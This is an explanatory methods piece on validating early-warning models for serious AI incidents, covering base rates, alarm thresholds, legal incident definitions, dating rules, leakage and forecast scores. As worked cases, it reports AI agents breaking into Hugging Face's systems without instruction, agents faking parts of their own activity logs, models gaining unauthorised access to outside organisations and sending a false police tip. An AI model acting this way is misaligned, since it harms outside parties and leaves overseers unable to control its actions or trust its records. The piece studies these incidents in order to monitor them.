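# Validating early-warning models for serious AI incidents

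## What an early-warning model for AI incidents does, and why rarity makes it hard to judge

An early-warning model for AI incidents is a rule or a statistical model that gives a risk score, or raises an alarm, before an incident happens. The score can apply to a company, a single AI system or a period of time. A regulator could use the model to choose which developer to inspect next, and a developer could use it to decide whether to delay a release. Validating the model means comparing its warnings with what happened afterwards, in cases not used to build it.

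An early-warning model tries to predict serious incidents, and whoever validates it has to write down what counts as one before the test begins. The Institute for Security and Technology's think-tank analysis *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* collects several candidates from mid-2026, in which a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) broke through the boundaries set for it and took actions on real systems that nobody had specifically authorised. Such cases are so few that a poor model can look accurate by luck, or because predicting "no incident" is usually right. The public also learns of them mostly from the companies involved, so nobody outside can be sure that the list is complete.

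### What goes into a model, and what comes out

The most obvious input to an early-warning model is the results of developers' pre-release tests, but these tests are too small to catch rare behaviour reliably. If one request in a million triggers some dangerous behaviour, a test of a thousand requests will almost certainly miss it, while a product that answers a billion requests will show it about a thousand times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by estimating the probability that each test query produces the behaviour. It finds that the highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the number of queries grows, and uses this pattern to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times the query volume of the test.

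The scale of deployment therefore has to go in as well. It is also needed to make sense of incident counts, because a raw count is a product of several things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55% across incidents of every severity. The count alone cannot show whether the systems became more dangerous, more people used them or more journalists wrote about them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, insist on keeping these factors apart. Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, conclude that such databases cannot measure risk without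 further data on how widespread the systems are and how often their incidents get reported.

Past incidents are a rough input in other ways too. The developer is unknown for almost half of the incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which weakens any score assigned to individual developers. A single database entry can also represent many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

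Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, ought to help in judging early-warning models because they usually outnumber disasters. Mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Some official definitions, including that of a "serious incident" in the EU AI Act, also exclude near misses.

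An early-warning model usually produces a score, such as a probability of 0.12 that a given developer will have a serious incident next quarter. Someone has to choose an alarm threshold, and the model raises an alarm when the score is at or above it.

### Three kinds of model

A forecast of incident counts estimates how many incidents a database will record in a coming year. A team at an Apart Research hackathon fitted one to the AI Incident Database. Verbal warning levels grade the overall situation in words. The scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, at which control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. A risk score gives a named developer or system a number or a grade, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does for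 nine AI companies.

An inspector choosing between developers needs a risk score for each one. A search in autumn 2026 found no published score of this kind that had been properly validated, meaning tested against serious incidents that came later. One may exist privately, since an insurer or a developer would have reasons not to publish it. More broadly, Mengesha and colleagues also know of no validated method for monitoring AI systems after deployment.

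For developers, the closest equivalent is the AI Safety Index. A panel of seven experts graded companies from A to F, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, and their grades were averaged to produce the final scores. The method described with the index does not include comparing grades with later incidents. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grades and both reported incidents of the kind described above that same summer. The grades may have little to do with incident risk, which the panel did not set out to forecast, or companies with better grades may look harder for incidents and disclose more of what they find. Choosing between these explanations would require data beyond the grades and incident reports, showing which companies looked for incidents and how hard they looked.

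The best attempt for a named system is OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company replayed earlier user conversations with a new model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, registered in advance how often it expected 20 kinds of misbehaviour to occur after release, and then measured the real rates. Across this test and several retrospective ones, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI both made and checked these forecasts, but outsiders could try the same thing, because the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, 2026), reports that simulations built on public chat data remain informative about real misbehaviour rates. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. One of the misbehaviours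 it forecast, a model lying about its use of a tool, is also far less severe than a serious incident.

Other scoring systems start from past incidents. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) describe a tool that matches a new AI product with historical incidents and rates the likelihood of a similar failure. They trained it on records up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months. For each product, the language model GPT-4o judged which of two retrieved incidents was more relevant, the one chosen by the tool or the one chosen by a plain text-matching method. GPT-4o, which had also supplied the training labels, preferred the tool's choice 128 times out of 150. The test did not check whether any of the products later had an incident, so it was not a forward test of the tool's likelihood ratings.

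*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 1,200 recorded incidents to score 29 groups of technical weakness. It then varied the inputs at random in a simulation to measure how much the scores changed. A score can stay stable in this simulation and still be unrelated to which systems fail.

### An invented dataset and the four outcomes of an alarm

This example is invented because there is no real validation to walk through. Suppose someone follows 20 AI developers for five years, or 20 quarters, which gives 400 developer-quarters (one developer observed for one quarter). A serious incident occurs in 8 of them, so the base rate, the share of developer-quarters with a serious incident, is 8/400, or 2%.

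An equally invented model scores every developer at the start of every quarter and raises 40 alarms over the five years. Each developer-quarter then ends in one of four ways:

| Invented data | Serious incident | No serious incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 6 (correct alarms) | 34 (false alarms) | 40 |
| No alarm | 2 (misses) | 358 (correct silences) | 360 |
| Total | 8 | 392 | 400 |

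The usual measures are ratios of these cells:

- Sensitivity, the share of incidents that were preceded by an alarm, is 6/8 = 75%.
- Specificity, the share of incident-free units without an alarm, is 358/392 = 91.3%.
- Precision, the share of alarms that were followed by an incident, is 6/40 = 15%.
- Accuracy, the share of all units in which the model was right, is (6 + 358)/400 = 91%.

An inspector who followed up every alarm would have made 40 visits, of which 6 (15%) would have coincided with a serious incident and 34 would not. Following up the alarms may still be worthwhile, because that rate is seven and a half times the 2% expected from visiting developers at random. When the model raised no alarm, the risk was 2 in 360, or about 0.6%.

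On the same invented data, a model that never raises an alarm is wrong in 8 developer-quarters and right in the other 392, so its accuracy is 98%. That is seven percentage points higher than that of the model that caught six of the eight incidents. The score is high because 98% of the developer-quarters had no incident, and accuracy counts each of them as a success when the model raises no alarm.

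Useless rules also outscore real models in published work. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, reports an example from R-Judge, a set of 571 records of agent behaviour, 52.7% of them labelled "unsafe". A rule that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on F1, a common measure that combines sensitivity and precision. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, even though all five could to some degree tell safe from unsafe. The rule scores well because most of the records are labelled unsafe. On the invented data, its F1 would be about 0.04. Which useless rule looks good depends on the base rate and the measure, so a validator should run both an always-alarm and a never-alarm rule alongside the model.

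Rarity also lowers precision, even when the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If serious incidents occurred in 20% of the 400 developer-quarters instead of 2%, the invented model would catch 60 of 80 incidents and raise about 28 false alarms, for a precision of 68%. At a base rate of 0.2%, its precision would be 1.7%, or one useful alarm in about sixty. A regulator can therefore learn very little about how a model will perform on rare, serious incidents from its precision in a setting where incidents are frequent, such as a collection of minor malfunctions.

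### What a validation has to answer

An early-warning model needs to be tested on whether it warns usefully at a threshold fixed beforehand. The number of alarms in the invented dataset, 40, depends on the threshold. A lower threshold might have caught all eight incidents but produced many more false alarms, and someone who already knows the outcomes can pick whichever threshold makes the model look best.

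The result could be luck, because the 75% sensitivity is based on only eight incidents. If the model had missed one more, its sensitivity would have been 62.5%.

The recorded outcomes may be incomplete. Suppose that two more serious incidents happened in the invented dataset and the developers never disclosed them. If both fell in quarters with an alarm, two of the "false" alarms were correct and the true sensitivity is 8/10, or 80%. If both fell in quarters without an alarm, it is 6/10, or 60%. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a developer that relies on its monitors will miss some. Developers may also leave incidents undisclosed. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, after models in a security evaluation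 at OpenAI compromised another AI company's systems, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had been undiscovered or undisclosed. Anyone who had filled in a table like the one above before that summer would have recorded those cases as incident-free.

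## Defining the incident, the unit of prediction and the warning window

The invented dataset contains eight serious incidents, but a real validator would have to decide what to count before reaching such a number. The validator has to define what counts as serious, who or what the model makes predictions about, how far ahead it has to warn and how to date an incident. The validator should record these decisions in a written protocol before the first score, because each one can change whether a warning counts as a false alarm or the lack of a warning counts as a miss.

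### Legal definitions and deadlines

Borrowing a legal definition is tempting, because lawmakers wrote it without any particular model in mind. The laws differ, however, in what they count.

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure, to report these incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026)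 expected the guidelines for this article to take effect in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Validators will therefore get little data from Article 73 before those dates.

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* notes that the Commission published a standard form for these reports in November 2025. The Act requires reporting "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets limits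 of 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours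 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The federal government has no comparable statute. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that the published account of the demand mentions no compliance monitoring or sanctions.

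NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary federal guidance published on October 16, defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or safeguards set by their operator. The definition covers incidents during development and testing as well as in use, whether or not they affect anyone outside. It excludes actions that an attacker manipulated the agent into taking, because the agencies treat these as instructed. The agencies ask developers to share control incidents and near misses with two federal centres, but this is also voluntary (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

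### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21. Whether this counts as a serious incident depends on the definition used, though most people would call it one.

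| Rule | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | The breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In most cases | "Without undue delay" | OpenAI notified the EU; lawyers dispute whether the Act applied |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In most cases | 2 to 15 days | Outside it: high-risk duties postponed |
| California, SB 53 | In three of four categories | 15 days, or 24 hours | Officials: below the threshold |
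| New York, RAISE Act | In three of four categories | 72 hours | Law not yet in effect |
| Federal guidance | No | Voluntary | Fits the definition |

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", the local news site Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena had been less certain in July. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. They thought it arguable that the test was not "designed to elicit" an attack on a real company, but public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That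 strengthens the case for deception but does not help show that catastrophic risk increased, so careful readers of SB 53 could still label the breach differently.

According to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, European officials said on July 31 that OpenAI had informed them before going public, as had Anthropic, which had just disclosed breaches of its own. That OpenAI gave notice does not prove that the law required it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's breach was reportable but that future ones may not be, while *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both requests for information, according to Euronews reporting summarised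 in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

"Reported to the EU" is an unreliable label. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's agents had turned into a message board. It told the news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office knew about another OpenAI incident, known as RubyGems, and was in contact with the company but had no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the Act is not entirely clear about how serious a reportable incident must be. A validator who counts only formal reports would include the wiki and leave out RubyGems for reasons that may have nothing to do with severity.

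The choice among these definitions can determine whether validation is possible at all. Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover the wiki episode either, or the breaches that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. If SB 53 defined the outcome, none of these events would be a positive case. With no positive cases, sensitivity cannot be calculated, and a model that never raises an alarm makes no errors. The federal definition could include all of these events.

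The severity cut-off also changes how many incidents count as positives. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested ten incidents against criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. It classified five as "escalate", two as the milder "alert" and three as "discard". A validator would therefore have five positives if only "escalate" counts, or seven if "alert" counts too.

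Some definitions are also hard to apply consistently. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer would have to map every relevant EU obligation before it could recognise a breach of fundamental rights in its own data. They contrast this with the EU's rules for financial firms (DORA), which use measurable limits such as more than 100,000 affected clients or an outage of over 24 hours. Two people can apply limits like these to the same event independently and agree on the label.

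For the invented dataset, suppose the protocol defines a serious incident as an uninstructed action by a developer's AI system that gains unauthorised access to an outside party's systems, or that kills or seriously injures someone. The Hugging Face breach would count without anyone having to decide what the agents intended. People who have not seen the model's scores should decide borderline cases. The legal classifications can go in separate columns, so that the validator can repeat the analysis under each one without changing the main result.

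### Who or what the model makes predictions about

The invented example uses the developer-quarter as its unit, so the July breach counts as a positive for OpenAI, whose agents caused it, and not for Hugging Face, which suffered it. If the unit were the released AI system, the table would have no row for part of the breach, because one of the two models involved was unreleased. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to run their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards, so a list of released systems would leave out some of the riskiest ones.

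The list of developers also has to be fixed before the first quarter begins. A company added to the dataset because it has just had an incident adds a guaranteed positive, while similar companies without incidents stay off the list. This raises the base rate and can train the model to detect whatever made that company newsworthy.

Some harm cannot be attributed to a single developer. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe how pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to each other and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. They criticise the draft Article 73 guidelines for assuming that an incident involves one system and one occurrence. A protocol could defensibly assign such an event to every developer whose system contributed or exclude it, but the two choices give different incident totals.

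Other harms are always present at some level, so a warning cannot come before they start. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in rate, severity or distribution. A validation study could adapt this by defining the incident as the first quarter in which the rate exceeds a limit written down in advance.

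### One event or many

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests the company had misconfigured. This could count as one incident because it had a single cause, or as three because it had three victims. In the German wiki case, ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that independent researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. A dataset that automatically turns log entries into incidents would count thousands of incidents on this one website, which would be odd.

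Using the developer-quarter as the unit of prediction partly settles how to count incidents, because several breaches by one developer in one quarter count as one positive. Counting each breach separately can change the measured sensitivity a great deal. In the invented dataset, the model raised an alarm in six of the eight positive developer-quarters, a sensitivity of 75%. Suppose one of those eight contained five breaches from the same faulty test and the other seven contained one each, for a total of 12 breaches. If the model raised an alarm in the quarter with five, it caught 10 of the 12 breaches, or 83%. If it missed that quarter, it caught 6 of the 12, or 50%.

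SB 53 has no rule for combining related incidents. DORA requires financial firms to combine those that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues adapt the idea to AI by grouping incidents that have a common technical, capability-related or contextual cause and occur within a set period. A root-cause rule suits an early-warning model well because incidents caused by one faulty test set-up count as a single event to predict. However, the rule depends on an investigation having found the cause. If no cause has been published, the protocol needs a fallback, such as treating all breaches from the same test as linked.

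Linked events can also fall in different quarters. In 2026 an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form instead submitted incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. These could count as 20 events, as two positive developer-quarters or as one incident that began in May. The protocol for the invented dataset treats linked actions as one incident, dated to the first action.

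### Which date is the date of the incident

An incident has at least three dates: when it occurred, when the developer detected it and when others learned of it. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer reports that the company detected this in late September and that the police department heard of it in early October. The tip belongs to the third quarter if it is dated by occurrence or detection, but to the fourth if it is dated by notification. An alarm raised for Anthropic on October 1 would therefore be correct if the tip is dated by notification and false otherwise. A later section covers how much such delays distort a model's results.

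Even the date of an incident can be uncertain. The German wiki episode ran from May 11 to July 2, so it spanned two quarters. In the Hugging Face case, Mission Local reports that the agents accessed the internet without authorisation between June and July, and the break-in at Hugging Face came in July. The incident may belong to the second quarter if it starts when agents escape their operator's limits, but it belongs to the third under the definition used for the invented dataset, which requires access to an outside party's systems.

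Deadlines in reporting laws run from discovery, so a report filed on time in California can describe an incident that happened months earlier. SB 53 reports must include the date of occurrence, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but they are exempt from the state's public records law, so an outside validator may never see that date.

The date of occurrence is the right one for an early-warning model, because an inspector wants to arrive before the harm. The other two dates still belong in the dataset because they show which information existed when the model produced each score.

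### How far ahead the warning has to come

In the invented dataset, the warning window, the period in which an incident counts as predicted, runs from the score at the start of a quarter to the quarter's end. An alarm could therefore come anywhere from one day to three months before an incident. If an inspector needs three weeks to arrange a visit, the alarm comes too late to help with an incident in the second week of the quarter. Suppose this applies to one of the six incidents the model predicted. Counting it as a miss lowers sensitivity from 6/8 (75%) to 5/8 (62.5%). The person who will act on the alarms should set the minimum lead time before anyone knows how many incidents it will exclude.

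A longer window makes any model look more precise. If a warning counts as correct when an incident occurs in the same quarter or the next one, each of the eight incidents can make two developer-quarters positive, the one in which it occurred and the one before. The base rate then rises from 2% to as much as 4%. An inspector who visits developers at random would appear to be right up to twice as often, with no change in the developers or the inspector's method. The precision of two models can be compared only if their windows are the same length.

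Frequent scoring creates a different problem by counting the same incident more than once. Suppose the model produces a new score every month and keeps the three-month window. The invented dataset now has 1,200 developer-months, and each incident falls inside the windows of three successive scores, which makes 24 positives. The base rate is still 2%, but the table seems to contain three times as much evidence as before, even though there are still only eight incidents. Weekly scoring with a 13-week window would produce 104 positives from the same eight incidents.

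The validator can count each incident once, and treat it as predicted if at least one alarm came early enough within the window before it. Repeated alarms for the same developer need a matching rule. One option is to treat them as a single alarm until the first alarm's window ends, since an inspector would not normally open a new inspection every week.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs include signs that appear only because the incident has already happened or someone already suspects it. The rule for dating incidents can allow this. Suppose the validator dates the false police tip to October, when the police learned of it, and the model produces a score on October 1. By then, Anthropic had known about the tip for several days. If the company had suspended the test in response, and "recently suspended a test" were one of the model's inputs, the model would get credit for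 predicting an incident that had happened in July. Press coverage, new safety measures and regulators' questions can cause leakage in the same way.

An early sign, however strongly it points to trouble, counts as leakage only if it was unavailable before the incident to the person who would have used the score. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, well before the July breach. An early-warning model run inside OpenAI could properly have used that information, but a regulator's model could not, because the regulator did not have it. The validator therefore needs to know the date on which each input became available, and has to work from copies of the data as they stood on that date rather than from database entries expanded after the incident.

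Research in hospital medicine has shown how late signs affect a model's measured performance. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic, repeatedly scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested it on about 77,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but it fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians had recognised the sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

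Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and start treatment, and the model calculates its score from records that include these orders. Much of the 0.87 therefore reflected what the doctors already knew. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in monitors of language-model output. Monitors with equal AUROC differed widely in how often they warned before a failure began.

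An earlier study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021), measured an AUROC of 0.63 for the sepsis model at the same university's hospital, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alarm threshold studied, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised alarms for 18% of all hospital stays. In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and that it now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures do not measure the revised version, which needs its own test.

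A validator can repeat the Michigan comparison for an AI early-warning model by calculating the model's performance on three sets of scores: all scores, those from before the incident, and those from before anyone at the developer suspected a problem. If performance is much worse on the third set than on the first, the model is mostly flagging problems the developer already knew about.

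## Choosing performance measures for rare incidents

Once a validator has defined and dated the incidents, every developer-quarter is a correct alarm, a false alarm, a miss or a correct silence. Statisticians have proposed dozens of measures that combine the counts of these four outcomes into one number, and two of these measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. The protocol should therefore name its measures before anyone sees the results.

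### Measures that need an alarm threshold

Threshold-dependent measures count alarms, so they describe a model at only one threshold. The table gives the formulas for sensitivity, specificity and precision, and adds three more measures.

| Measure | Formula | Invented data | What a user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | correct alarms / all incidents | 6/8 = 75% | How many incidents the model catches |
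| Specificity | correct silences / all incident-free units | 358/392 = 91.3% | How often an incident-free unit is spared an alarm |
| Precision | correct alarms / all alarms | 6/40 = 15% | How likely an alarm is to be right |
| False alarms per year | false alarms / years observed | 34/5 = 6.8 | How much work the false alarms cause |
| F1 | 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + misses) | 12/48 = 0.25 | How the model does on a fixed blend of sensitivity and precision |
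| Likelihood ratio | sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 0.75/0.087 = 8.6 | How much an alarm raises the odds of an incident |

Specificity is easy to misread when incidents are rare, because even a high value can mean many false alarms. At a specificity of 91.3%, a model raises false alarms in 8.7% of 392 developer-quarters, or 34 in total. Reporting false alarms per year expresses this error rate as a workload. The workload grows with the number of developers covered, so a regulator watching 40 similar developers instead of 20 should expect 13.6 false alarms a year.

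F1 ignores cases where a rule correctly raises no alarm, so a rule that never raises one scores 0 on F1 instead of the 98% it scores on accuracy. But F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight, and a regulator who considers a missed breach far worse than a wasted visit cannot change those weights.

The likelihood ratio is multiplied by the odds of an incident before an alarm to give the odds after one. In the invented dataset, the odds of a serious incident before an alarm are 8 to 392, or 1 to 49. Multiplying them by 8.6 gives 6 to 34, which is the precision of 15% written as odds. For a quarter without an alarm, the ratio is 0.25/0.913, or 0.27, so the odds fall to about 27% of what they were.

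### How the base rate changes precision

Precision falls as incidents become rarer, as the first section noted, because the base rate is part of its formula:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The next table keeps the invented model's sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only how long it takes for eight incidents to accumulate.

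| Base rate | Developer-quarters with 8 incidents | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 6 | 6.2 | 49% |
| 2% | 400 | 6 | 34 | 15% |
| 0.2% | 4,000 | 6 | 346 | 1.7% |

The model would need a specificity of about 99.85% to reach 50% precision at the lowest of these base rates, or 6 false alarms in 4,000 developer-quarters instead of 346. Its actual performance could be worse than the table shows, because if incidents became rarer after developers fixed the predictable causes, the remaining ones would probably be harder to foresee, and sensitivity would fall too.

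A test set with as many incidents as incident-free units hides this problem. On such a set, the invented model would have a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.82, even though the model itself had not changed. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Noren, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) lists such unrealistic balance among the main reasons why models for rare events look better than they are.

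*Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting* used real diabetes data to test models that predict dangerously low blood sugar an hour ahead. These episodes had a prevalence of about 4%. When the researchers repeated the test on a balanced subset, F1 rose markedly while sensitivity stayed about the same. They concluded that the low precision in the original test came mainly from the rarity of these episodes rather than a weakness in the models. That is a fair defence of the models, but a patient would still get as many false alarms.

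Models that rank cases well can still have low precision when positive cases are rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports on RARE25, an international competition to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. The competition used a large test set with a realistic share of positive cases. Several teams ranked patients well, but at thresholds low enough to catch nearly all cases, every team's precision was below 4%.

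### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists had this argument in the 1880s. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools his results for the first three months:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
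| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley scored his tornado forecasts by the share that were correct, which was 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts were still informative, because a tornado followed 28% of his warnings and fewer than 1% of his other forecasts. Finley also cautioned that his tornado reports were incomplete, so unreported tornadoes may have followed some of the 72 warnings counted as false alarms.

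Gilbert proposed a score that removes the hits a forecaster would get by chance. Someone issuing 100 warnings at random would have hit about 1.8 of the 51 tornadoes (100 × 51 / 2,803). Gilbert subtracted this number from the hits and also from the total of hits, misses and false alarms:

Gilbert score = (28 − 1.8) / (28 + 23 + 72 − 1.8) = 0.216

For the invented early-warning model, the score is 0.126. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce suggested a simpler formula later in 1884:

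Peirce score = sensitivity − false alarm rate

The false alarm rate is the share of incident-free units with an alarm, or 1 − specificity. Finley's forecasts score 0.523 and the invented model scores 0.66. A rule that always warns and a rule that never warns both score 0, which solves the problem Gilbert found. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, which is closely related to the net benefit measure in the next section.

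The Peirce score also has a weakness with rare events. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather-research centre, explains that the score approaches sensitivity as events become rarer, because correct forecasts of no event make up most of the table. If Finley had issued 72 more false alarms, his Peirce score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50, but his precision would have fallen from 28% to 16%.

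Even specialists can misinterpret these scores. CAWCR calculates an odds ratio of 45 for Finley's tornado forecasts, which means that the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high when Finley forecast one as when he didn't. But CAWCR describes the 45 as the odds that a tornado forecast was a hit, and those odds were 28 to 72.

Meteorologists later built scores for events that are rare because they are extreme, such as very heavy rain. As the definition of "extreme" gets stricter, sensitivity and the false alarm rate usually both fall towards zero, which drags the Peirce score to zero even for skilful forecasts. Ferro and Stephenson (2011) proposed an extremal dependence index that compares how fast the two rates fall, using natural logarithms:

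extremal dependence index = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

Suppose sensitivity (H) equals the false alarm rate (F) raised to some power d. The index then equals (1 − d)/(1 + d), which stays the same however rare the event becomes. For the invented model, d is about 0.12 and the index is 0.79. If the relationship held as a validator tightened the severity cut-off until the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, sensitivity and the Peirce score would both fall to 0.44, while the index would stay at 0.79.

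This makes the index suitable for comparing a model's skill on minor and severe incidents, but it is a poor guide to whether the model is worth using. The formula does not include the number of false alarms per correct alarm, and a model with no false alarms gets the maximum score of 1 even if it caught only one incident in eight.

### Measures that use the scores themselves

An alarm table discards information because it treats a developer just above the threshold the same as one far above it. To calculate measures that use the full scores, suppose the invented model gives each developer-quarter one of four probabilities and raises an alarm at 0.10 or higher.

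| Predicted probability (invented) | Developer-quarters | Expected incidents | Observed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 160 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.002 | 200 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 8.0 | 8 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which the Michigan researchers used to test the Epic Sepsis Model, measures how well the scores rank the units. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. Pairing each of the eight incidents with each of the 392 incident-free developer-quarters gives 3,136 pairs. The validator counts the pairs in which the incident has the higher score, adds half the number of ties, and divides by the number of pairs. The result is 2,838/3,136, or 0.90.

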